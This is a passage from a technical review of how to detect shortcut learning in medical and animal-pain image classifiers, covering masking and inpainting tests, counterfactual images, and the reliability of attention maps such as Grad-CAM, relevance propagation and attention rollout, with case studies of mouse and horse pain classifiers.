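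For all five conditions, the ordinary networks, trained on whole X-rays, did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. When shown only the lungs, cut out along their contour, they scored near or below chance on effusion, pneumonia and partly collapsed lung. They did much better when shown a box around the lungs, which suggests that they relied on something nearby. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the mask over the lungs step by step. For most conditions, the biggest drop in score came only when the mask covered most of the image, and the pneumonia score stayed above chance until the mask covered all of it.

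Some of the signs outside the lungs are legitimate. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, is still visible when a contour mask hides only the lungs, and effusion collects around their edges. To test how much a person could diagnose, the researchers gave 75 masked and unmasked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The resident found two of the 35 instances of the conditions in images with the lungs hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still in view. The test was small, with one reader and 75 images, and the resident also found some unmasked images difficult without knowing the direction of the X-ray. Still, the networks were clearly using information that the resident wasn't.

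The low scores on lungs-only images are harder to interpret. The lungs contained enough information to detect effusion, since networks trained on lungs alone detected it well. The ordinary networks may have learned to rely on other regions, or the black surroundings may have disrupted their predictions. The researchers compared each network's internal summary of a masked image with its summary of the whole image, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed along the contour but only 0.76 with the lungs alone, so the networks did worst on the images least like their training images. The good scores with the lungs removed are therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the low scores with the lungs alone.

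The eye results were more reassuring, since they were roughly what we would expect from a classifier that judges by the disc. When training and test images were masked in the same way, the AUC was 0.68 for whole images, 0.78 for the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc hidden along its contour, and 0.44 with it hidden behind a box. An earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues used different eye photographs and found good performance with the disc removed, so a result for one glaucoma dataset may not hold for another.

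In a further test, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible disc region in the images of one class only. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to a perfect 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, even though disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The enlarged region also included a ring of surrounding tissue, so size may not be the only cue that changed. Either way, a classifier can rely on the wrong feature within the right part of the image, and the first two tests would miss this.

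The researchers also tested the networks on whole images from other collections. For the five chest conditions, networks trained without the lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, and those trained on whole images had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72. For glaucoma, the networks trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.65, and all the others were close to 0.5. Shortcuts that work in only one hospital could explain these low scores, but the networks trained on masked images had not been trained on whole ones, which could also have lowered their scores.

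### When blanking changes the answer

A photograph with a black rectangle over the face is unlike anything in the training set, so the rectangle alone may change the prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from brain scans. A network correctly found a tumour in a complete scan, but classified the scan as healthy when the researchers blacked out other parts and left the tumour visible. The errors tended in the same direction across many scans, even when the researchers avoided blanking the central areas where tumours were most likely.

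This tendency is called missingness bias. Researchers measure it by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer on blanked images (q) and on the originals (p):

missingness bias = Σ q × log(q / p), summed over the possible answers

The result is 0 if the proportions stay the same. Suppose a classifier answers "pain" on half of the original images and on 20% of the blanked ones. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19. The measure is only meaningful for regions blanked at random, because a good pain classifier should change its answers if the developer hides every face.

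The bias affects the first two tests differently. If blanking pushes every answer towards "no pain", a classifier can fail on face-only images even if it normally uses the face. But the same bias can't explain a score of 71% with the face hidden. Half the images in the invented test set show pain, so always answering "no pain" would score 50%. To score higher, the classifier must use some information that differs between the two labels.

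The shape of a blacked-out area can still reveal information about what it hides. If animals in pain flatten their ears, for example, a black silhouette of the head still shows that sign of pain. One network in the ImageNet study scored 55.8% when a black silhouette replaced the object and 34.0% when a black box did, although the silhouette also left more of the background visible. The safest way to hide a face is with a box of the same size and position in every image, because even the size of a fitted box can provide a clue.

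Developers can check for the effects of blanking by repeating the test with different fills. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) placed cut-out objects on black, white, and random noise in which coarse patterns were stronger than fine ones. If a result appears with only one fill, that fill probably caused it.

Another control is to hide random patches of the same total area. In the invented example, hiding the face lowers accuracy by 17 points, from 88% to 71%. If hiding an equal area elsewhere lowers accuracy by four points, roughly 13 of the 17 points come from losing the face. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compared the effects of hiding shortcut regions, task regions and random regions. Hiding the task regions consistently reduced performance, while hiding the shortcut regions reduced it much less and sometimes improved it. Random masking also sometimes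 caused a severe drop when the researchers hid many small cells instead of fewer large ones, so the random patches should match the real mask in both shape and total area.

The effect of masking also depends on the type of network. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and processes each as a separate unit, so a developer can leave patches out instead of painting them black. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples that transformers classified correctly with patches left out, while a standard 50-layer convolutional network misclassified the masked images. The patches have to be removed, though, because painting them black can still change a transformer's answer, as it did in Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan example.

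### Removing and adding one cue on skin images

A realistic edit avoids most of these problems. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used inpainting to test a skin-cancer classifier for one suspected shortcut. Their images came from the public ISIC archive. A coloured patch appeared beside the lesion in 46% of the 19,298 benign images but in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a 16-layer network, standard at the time, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest.

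To remove the patches, the researchers trained a second network to fill gaps with plausible skin, using only images without patches. They enlarged the masks slightly because a leftover rim of colour could have led this network to paint the patch back in. To add patches, they copied them from benign images into 361 malignant test images, leaving out images in which the patch would have covered part of the lesion.

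They measured reliance on the patch as the average change in the predicted probability, ignoring its direction:

reliance = average of |probability after the edit − probability before the edit|

| Edit | Average change | Answers that changed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the patch from benign images | 0.268 | 21.1% | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Add a patch to malignant images | 0.462 | 69.5% | 88.6% | 19.1% |

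Adding a patch made the classifier miss about four in five cancers. Removing patches was far less dangerous, since the classifier still recognised most of the benign lesions. A developer who tested only removal might therefore have decided the shortcut was tolerable.

Nauta and colleagues ran two controls on the editing. When they inpainted random ovals in images without patches, most predictions barely changed, and the share of cancers detected fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%. Some of the larger changes occurred when the oval covered part of the lesion, and a few when it erased ruler marks, which are more common in malignant images and may be another shortcut. The researchers also inpainted the exact areas where they had added patches to malignant images. The large drops disappeared, so the patches had caused them, not the loss of the skin underneath.

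A third comparison shows that adding a patch probably overstates how much the classifier relies on the shortcut. The researchers trained another classifier on images from which they had removed every patch, so it could not have learned to connect patches with benign lesions. Removing patches from the test images changed only 0.6% of its answers, but adding them to malignant images changed 33.5%. They suspect that the patches affected its answers because its training images contained none. If so, part of the original classifier's 69.5% may also come from the unusual combination of a malignant lesion and a patch. Errors from this cause would be just as dangerous to patients, but may need a different remedy.

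Developers should test removal and addition separately for another reason. *What is Missing?* (2026), which recreated the coloured-patch problem with artificial patches, points out that a classifier can learn to ignore a patch but still treat its absence as evidence of cancer. Similarly, after a pain classifier is trained against a stitches shortcut, stitches might no longer raise the pain score, but their absence might still lower it.

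This test works only for a cue that the developer already suspects and can outline. It also depends on the inpainting network, which may have learned shortcuts of its own. Xiao and colleagues avoided such networks because they worried that one filling a gap in a picture of a flower might paint in an insect.

### Generated counterfactual images

Newer image generators can change the condition itself and are meant to leave the rest of the image unchanged. They produce counterfactual images, which show how the same patient might look with one thing different. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editor that adds a finding named in a short text prompt to a real chest X-ray. To test four existing classifiers, they made six edited versions of each patient's normal X-ray, each with a different finding, and checked whether the classifiers' scores for the other findings also changed.

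Adding a single finding changed every classifier's predictions for all the other findings. ElixrB was the most affected when predicting pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, where its scores rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers treat any sign of illness as evidence for other illnesses.

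How much of this is a shortcut depends on whether the editor changed only what the prompt asked for. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic and, for each of the six findings tested, saw it in 89% to 99% of the images where the prompt requested it. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of images when the prompt asked for fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% when it asked for something else, so a classifier that reported an enlarged heart in those images was right. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger for pairs such as fluid in the lungs and hernia, where the added finding is medically unrelated to the other one the classifier reported.

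The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too high. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the editor may make changes that people can't see but a classifier can detect.

The same problem could arise with faces. A generator trained on a laboratory's own photographs may have learned to associate pain with dim light, and might darken the picture whenever it tightens an animal's eyelids. A developer could check for this by measuring background brightness before and after each edit. The developer could also run images through the generator without requesting any change, to measure how much the processing alone affects the classifier's scores.

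It is also unclear how much these images help the people who approve a classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find them useful for auditing. For now, generated images are best for suggesting which cue to examine. When the cue is easy to outline, simply removing it or swapping the background, with the matching controls, gives a result that is easier to trust.

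## Making attention maps and checking that they can be trusted

Altered-image tests cover only the cues a developer thinks of changing. An attention map shows how much each region of an image influenced one prediction, so it may reveal a cue that nobody suspected. It also leaves the image intact, which avoids the side effects of blanking. But every mapping method has choices built into it, and some popular methods produce convincing pictures that have little to do with what the classifier learned.

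### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The last convolutional layer may have hundreds of channels, and the rest of the network combines them into a score for each label.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a way to estimate how much each channel matters to the score for one label. Let y be the pain score before the network converts it to a probability, and let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of channel k at position (i, j). The channel's weight is the average gradient of the score over all Z positions:

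αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

A positive weight means that the pain score would rise if the pattern appeared more strongly. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In an invented example, one channel responds to tight eyelids, with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 at the eyes. Another responds to cage bars, with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5 at the cage. A third responds to relaxed ears, with a weight of −0.3 and a value of 3 at the ears. The weighted sums are 2.0 at the eyes, 1.0 at the cage and −0.9 at the ears. The method sets negative sums to 0, so the map leaves out the relaxed ears, which are evidence against "pain". A developer should therefore also make a map for "no pain".

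Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used produced maps of 14 × 14 cells, so in an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. In a small face, one cell could contain the eyelid, the brow and the edge of a shadow. Grad-CAM also gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, so the map highlights a pattern wherever it appears, even if it matters only near the eyes.

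### Layer-wise relevance and deep Taylor decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the classifier's score back through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) described the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method's main constraint, conservation, is that the relevance in every layer adds up to the original score.

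Suppose neuron i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron k in the layer above with weight wᵢₖ. It contributes aᵢwᵢₖ to k, and it gets back the same proportion of k's relevance:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and the three neurons below it contributed 3, 1 and −1 (a total of 3), they receive 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Unlike Grad-CAM, this map can show evidence against the label.

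The formula becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel out, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A common fix, the ε-rule, moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. Another version, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately. The choice of rule can change the map, and developers often combine the two. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule for the final layers of a tissue classifier and the αβ-rule for its convolutional layers.

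Deep Taylor decomposition gives this procedure a mathematical basis. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, start from a root point x̃, an image as close as possible to the real image x but with a score of zero. For a pain classifier, this would ideally be the same face without the signs of pain. The relevance of pixel p is approximately

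Rₚ = (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) × (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

where f is the pain score. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the pain-free version and the score is sensitive to that difference. Finding a root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so the deep version makes a separate, simpler decomposition for each neuron and passes the results down.

Conservation does not guarantee accuracy because, as Montavon and colleagues point out, it rules out little. A map that gives every pixel an equal share of the score satisfies it, and so does one that gives the whole score to the first pixel.

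### Attention rollout

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which the final layer uses to choose the label. In each layer, every token gathers information from all the tokens, including itself. The layer's attention matrix A has one row per token, and the weights in that row, which add up to 1, set how much the token takes from each. Transformers usually do several of these calculations in parallel, and a developer can average their matrices.

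A skip connection also carries each token's old content past the attention step and adds it to the new content. Attention rollout represents this by adding the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and halving the result so that each row still adds up to 1. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers together:

Ãₗ = ½(Aₗ + I)

rollout = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁

The class token's row of the final matrix, without its own entry, is the map.

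In an invented example, a two-layer transformer has one cage patch and one face patch. In the last layer, the class token gives 80% of its attention to the cage patch and 20% to the face patch. In the first layer, the cage patch gives 90% of its attention to the face patch and 10% to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. Rollout gives the cage 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the face 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28. The face therefore gets 56% of the attribution to patches, compared with 20% in the last layer's raw weights.

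Raw attention weights do not measure influence on the prediction, partly because information mixes between patches. A weight also shows only how much of one token's content another token receives, not how that content affects the score. A large weight has no effect if the content is close to zero or later layers do not use it, and a heavily weighted patch may lower the pain score rather than raise it. Rollout corrects only for the mixing and the skip connections. Its formula does not use the score, so it produces the same map for "pain" and "no pain".

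The two methods can produce different maps for the same image. In *Fully-attentive and interpretable*, Fiorentini, Onal Ertugrul and Salah (2022) used both to map one prediction from a pain-detection transformer. The last layer's weights were strongest on the forehead and cheeks, while rollout emphasised the inner brow, the corner of the lips and the cheeks.

### Turning the map into a number

A developer who looks at a coloured map and decides that it is "mostly on the face" can easily be misled by how much of the picture the face fills. The attribution ratio corrects for this:

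attribution ratio = share of attribution inside the face / share of pixels the face covers

A ratio of 1 means that the face gets exactly as much attribution as its size would predict. In these invented examples, the map that looks more reassuring has the lower ratio:

| Image | Attribution on the face | Pixels the face covers | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide view | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 3.33 |
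| Tight crop | 85% | 80% | 1.06 | 1.25 |

A uniform map would put 80% of its attribution on the face in the tight crop, so 85% is barely above that baseline. The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the face's share of the pixels, so ratios from differently cropped images are not directly comparable. Anyone reporting a ratio should also report how much of the image the face covers.

Positive and negative values in a relevance map can cancel out, so the developer needs to either take absolute values or keep only the positive ones, and treat every map the same way. In a coarse Grad-CAM map, attribution also extends past the outline of the face, so a collar just below the chin may count as part of the face.

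### Averaging over subjects

Papers often show only a few maps, and well-chosen images can make almost any classifier look sensible. The developer should calculate the ratio for every test image, average the ratios for each animal, and then average those results across animals.

Suppose one animal has 100 images with a ratio of 2.4, and two others have ten images each with a ratio of 0.9. The average over images is 2.15, which suggests that the classifier concentrates on faces. The average over animals is 1.4, and the classifier concentrates on the face for only one of the three. Resampling whole animals, as in the altered-image tests, gives an interval around the average. Separate averages for each label, and for correct and incorrect predictions, can reveal a shortcut that affects only some of the images.

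### Randomising the weights

A map of what a classifier learned should change if the developer destroys what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. After each step, they made a new map and measured how similar it was to the original.

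They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same whether the network was trained on shuffled or real labels, it cannot explain how the image relates to the label.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, did not, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together for finer detail. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the two guided methods produced almost the same maps as before. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that draws the outlines in a picture without using a classifier. A developer could mistake crisp outlines of an animal's eyes and ears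 for evidence of how the classifier recognises pain.

In maps made by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately. This matters for relevance maps, because the ε-rule is equivalent to multiplying gradient by input in some common networks. Whether a method passes can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. On one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

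*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer designed to show how much each patch contributes, and found low similarity between the maps from before and after randomising its weights. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still mark the wrong region.

A developer can run the same check on the attribution ratio. If the trained pain classifier has a ratio of 2.0 and the same network with random weights has a ratio of 1.9, most of the 2.0 comes from the pictures and the network's design.

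### Hiding the regions that the map marks

If a map correctly marks the regions that influenced a prediction, hiding them should change the prediction more than hiding other regions of the same size and shape. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 90% probability of pain. Hiding the fifth of the image that the map marks most strongly lowers this to 50%, while hiding a random fifth lowers it to 84% on average. The map passes this check because hiding the marked regions lowers the probability by 40 points, compared with 6 for random regions.

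Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2016. They hid patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the results with several kinds of map. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the patches in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM. These all show weak agreement. Guided Grad-CAM scored highest but failed the randomisation tests two years later, so a map needs to pass more than one kind of check.

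Blanking can also change predictions by making the image look unusual, so this test needs the same controls as any other altered-image test. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raise a further objection about suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the label but help a model use other features that do. For example, a shadow across the face may be equally common in animals with and without pain, but a classifier could use it to correct for how dark the eyelids look. Hiding the shadow would then make the predictions worse, so a map that marks it would pass the test. The developer might conclude that the shadow is a shortcut and remove it, even though it was helping the classifier read the eyelids.

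### Planting a shortcut on purpose

The most direct way to check an attention map is to test it on a classifier with a known shortcut. The developer adds a small mark to the training images of one label and trains a copy of the classifier on the altered training set. If adding the mark to test images with other labels changes the copy's answers, the copy uses the mark. A useful map should then highlight the mark for this copy, but not for a copy trained without it.

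Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it switched more than 85% of suitable images to the associated class, and as normal if each planted cue switched fewer than 10%.

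They then compared four gradient-based maps with an ideal map that marked only the planted cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated natural images score close to 0. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the age of the bones:

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 0.66 | 0.53 |
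| Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dogs, the plain gradient was closer to the ideal map for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that used the tag (0.71). A developer who had only one model and saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model relied on it.

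The maps did worse in the other conditions. None of them reliably revealed that a model used the background blur. On images without a tag, the maps gave no useful sign that the model relied on tags, so a developer who inspected only those images would have missed the problem.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit to deploy, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a model that used a shortcut was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model. The median with the maps was also 3 among people who had been warned. The only group to reject the model had been warned and used a different tool, which measures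 how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. But an earlier experiment also found that maps helped people only slightly. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture, after seeing how it had handled similar ones. Those who saw relevance maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not.

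### What the 2026 evidence adds

In a well-known 2019 success for attention maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that relevance maps of horse pictures highlighted a photographer's watermark. Because the watermark was more common in one class than the other, they concluded that the maps had exposed a shortcut. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

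One experiment used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs to train three groups of small convolutional networks. For the first group, a pale, see-through logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. For the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and the third group's training pictures had no logo. The networks in the first group learned the shortcut, as shown by the drop in their AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures in which the logo was equally common in both classes.

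They then tested all the networks on the same pictures, with and without the logo, and measured the attribution ratio for the logo's area using five kinds of map, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. In all three groups, the ratio was about 2 with the logo and about 1 without it. The logo's presence in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether it had been a shortcut in training or equally common in both classes explained only 2% or 3%. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen the logo in training.

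Clark and colleagues also reversed the pixel values, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. Networks trained on this version performed about as well as the earlier ones. But with two of the methods, including the ε-rule, the logo now got less attribution than the same area without a logo, and a third method gave this result for two of the three groups of networks. With the αβ-rule, the logo still got more. A map that depends this much on an arbitrary choice of encoding doesn't reliably show what a classifier uses.

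These results are limited because the networks had only three convolutional layers, and the researchers used default settings and did not test Grad-CAM or attention rollout. They also took absolute values, which preserve a picture's outlines even when the signs are scrambled, as the 2018 randomisation tests had shown, so signed maps might have separated the groups better. Some of the attribution in the third group may also be accurate, since the unfamiliar logo lowered those networks' performance a little. None of this explains why the maps barely distinguished networks that used the logo as a shortcut from those that had learned it was uninformative.

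The animal's face in a pain image has dark eyes, nostrils and whiskers, often against a plain wall, so its attribution ratio could be high simply because the face has more contrast than its surroundings. The developer can check for this by calculating the same ratio for an edge detector's output and for the raw image's brightness. If the pain classifier's ratio is 2.0 and the edge detector's is 1.8, the map is weak evidence that the classifier uses the face.

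### A map shows where, not what

Even a perfectly accurate map marks only a location, and several cues can share that location, so no check on the map can show which cue the classifier uses. A map centred on the face fits a classifier that judges by skin colour, brightness or the identity of the individual just as well as one that judges by expression.

An example published by Selvaraju and colleagues in 2016 shows a limitation of attention maps, though they did not present it as one. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Its Grad-CAM maps centred on the face and hair, which would look right for a pain classifier. But this network had learned to judge by gender, because 78% of the doctors in the pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues credit the maps with revealing the stereotype, and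 the network's mistakes supported that reading, since it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Without those mistakes and the counts of men and women, the maps would also have been consistent with a network that judged by age or expression.

Cues that affect the whole image are even harder for maps to reveal, because they have no particular location. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks relied so heavily on brightness that their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it was no longer linked to the label. The researchers gave the networks brightness as a separate input channel, so the maps could in principle have revealed the shortcut. But the share of attribution on that channel varied mostly with the brightness of the test picture,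 and was about the same for networks that had not learned the shortcut.

Attention maps are also poor at showing when a classifier relies on the absence of a cue. In the cat and dog experiment, a picture without the logo was probably of a cat, so networks that had learned the shortcut could use the logo's absence as evidence. Their maps still gave only average attribution to the area where the logo would have been. Similarly, if a pain classifier treats the absence of stitches as a sign that an animal is comfortable, the picture may contain nothing for the map to mark.

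### What maps are still good for

Maps can still be worth making because they take little compute and sometimes point to the right place. Grad-CAM needs one run through the network and part of a run back, with no retraining, so a developer can make a map for every test image. Hiding patches one by one takes at least ten times as long. In the 2022 experiments, the maps marked visible, localised cues, such as a hospital tag, when a model relied on them. In the doctor and nurse example, the researchers responded to the maps by adding images of male nurses and female doctors to the training data. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set, compared with 82% before.

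False alarms are tolerable in this role because each one requires only a follow-up test. If the maps highlight an ear tag, the developer can check the records for a link between ear tags and pain, then remove the tag by inpainting and see whether the classifier's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps from images that contain the suspected cue, and for the label that the cue predicts. For a tag linked to pain, the developer would make maps for the pain score from images of tagged animals.

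Clean-looking maps are much weaker evidence, because they can miss a shortcut that is diffuse, absent from the picture or on the face. Clark and colleagues argue that the same doubts apply to more complex procedures that use maps, such as clustering them to find unsuspected shortcuts or penalising attribution on the background during training. Those procedures have to be judged by whether the classifier's answers improve on altered images and at new sites, because the map-making method alone could produce better-looking maps.

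## What audits of pain and drowsiness classifiers have found

Researchers have made attention maps for drowsiness classifiers and for classifiers that judge pain in mice, horses, cats and people. In most of these studies, the researchers only looked at the maps. The clearest signs of a shortcut came from other checks, such as separate scores for each animal, a test on a second dataset, or labels for the facial signs themselves.

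### Mice after anaesthesia and surgery

In *Towards a fully automated surveillance of well-being status in laboratory mice*, Andresen, Wöllhaf and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 18,273 face images of 124 black-furred mice. Some mice had been anesthetized with isoflurane gas, some had been injected with ketamine and xylazine, 19 males had been castrated, and others had no procedure.

People had scored only 658 images on the Mouse Grimace Scale, too few to train on, so the researchers labelled images by when they were taken. If treated mice scored significantly higher than untreated ones at a given time after a procedure, every image from that time got the label "post-anesthetic/surgical effect". They also included two sets of images for which the difference was not significant. A mouse with a relaxed face 30 minutes after castration therefore has the same label as one that is grimacing.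 The label also covers more than pain, since anaesthesia alone is unlikely to hurt.

The best model was a 50-layer network already trained on everyday photographs. The researchers kept its layers fixed and trained only a new final layer. It classified 88.5% of images correctly when tested on mice it had not been trained on. Models for single procedures scored 93.4% for the injection, 89.5% for castration and 75.6% for isoflurane. Averaging the predictions for all images of one mouse at one time raised the injection score to 98.9%.

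Andresen and colleagues then made deep Taylor maps to check that the network was not using food pellets, ear marks or illumination. The maps mostly marked the mouse, especially the outlines of the ears, the eyes, the nose and the whiskers. They also marked the outline of the back and sometimes the neck and chest. The researchers inspected the maps only by eye and left measuring each part's contribution to future work.

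This is reasonable evidence about food pellets, because a pellet has its own place in the picture and a map could have marked it. It is weaker evidence about ear marks, the holes punched to tell mice apart, because a map that marks an ear can't show whether the network used the ear's position or the hole. The maps also couldn't rule out illumination, which has no particular location, and the researchers reported no test that varied it. They suggested that the nose tip mattered partly because it can turn paler after anaesthesia, but a change in the light can also make a nose look paler.

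The network could use the back as a cue because an automatic face finder cropped its images and sometimes included the back. The researchers cropped the human raters' images by hand, leaving out the body where possible, so the raters usually couldn't see this sign, which may come from the anaesthetic. The drugs may also affect cues on the face. In one picture taken after the injection, the map suggested that the network had relied mainly on the ears, and the researchers think the drugs probably make the ears droop.

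Andresen and colleagues also tested each model on the procedures it had not trained on, and accuracy fell in nearly all cases, so the 93.4% accuracy reached on one procedure is a poor guide to accuracy on another. They suggest that the procedures may produce different strengths of expression, so that a cut-off learned from one doesn't suit another, or different expressions. The models may also have learned cues specific to one procedure, such as drooping ears or something about how the pictures were taken. The drugs, the likely amount of pain and the timing all differed between procedures, so the results can't distinguish these explanations.

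### Horses in front of hay and bars

*Dynamics are Important for the Recognition of Equine Pain in Video* (Broomé, Gleerup and colleagues, 2019) describes the horse classifier that scored 75.4% when tested on horses it had not been trained on. The researchers had nearly ten hours of video of six horses, including 3 hours 41 minutes of horses in moderate, induced pain. The labels came from the recording protocol, so every frame of a clip had the same label. In each round, the researchers trained on four horses, used a fifth to decide when to stop training, and tested on the sixth.

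The best model used colour frames and optical flow, a measure of how each part of the picture moves, and analysed space and time together in every layer. A second model, VGG+LSTM, extracted features from each frame separately, then compared the frames. Their average accuracies were close, at 75.4% and 72.8%, but their scores for individual horses differed more. This table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of pain predictions that are correct with the share of pain cases that the model detects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

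| Test horse | Best model | VGG+LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.4 |
| 3 | 79.7 | 77.2 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 89.1 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 32.1 |
| 6 | 40.8 | 33.8 |

When the researchers inspected VGG+LSTM's classifications of horses 1 and 2, they found that it had sometimes treated hay in the corner or a barred background as a sign of pain. It did worst on horses 5 and 6, which stood in front of screens. Horse 6 is weak evidence that the background caused the errors, because both models did badly on it and it was young, playful and had not learned to stand still. Horse 5 is stronger evidence, since the other model scored 76.5 on the same videos.

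Horse 2 has the highest score in the table, 94.4, even though the model was not trained on that horse. Keeping the training and test horses separate was therefore not enough to expose the shortcut. The average accuracy would not have revealed it either, because the two models differed by less than three points.

For comparison, four veterinarians with expert training in horse pain judged 51 five-second clips from the same videos and averaged 58.0% accuracy. The best performer, with an F1 score of 72.2, had been present throughout the recordings. A model that beats experts may detect pain better than they do, but it may also use something in the videos that experts know to disregard.

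Broomé and colleagues published Grad-CAM maps for two sequences, using a version that shows only the most influential channel. They inspected the maps only by eye. The best model's maps mostly followed the horse, while VGG+LSTM's often moved to the background and back. One sequence showed a horse without induced pain that all four veterinarians had judged to be in pain, mostly because its eye looked tense. The best model classified it correctly, and its map covered the muzzle, the neck and the area around the eye. The researchers concluded that the model had relied mostly on the relaxed muzzle and upright head, but the map can't show this because it also covered the area around the eye.

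The paper describes the maps as an indication rather than conclusive evidence. It reports no test with the horses on other backgrounds, so its results don't show how many of VGG+LSTM's answers depended on the hay and bars.

### Cats, with landmarks and with pixels

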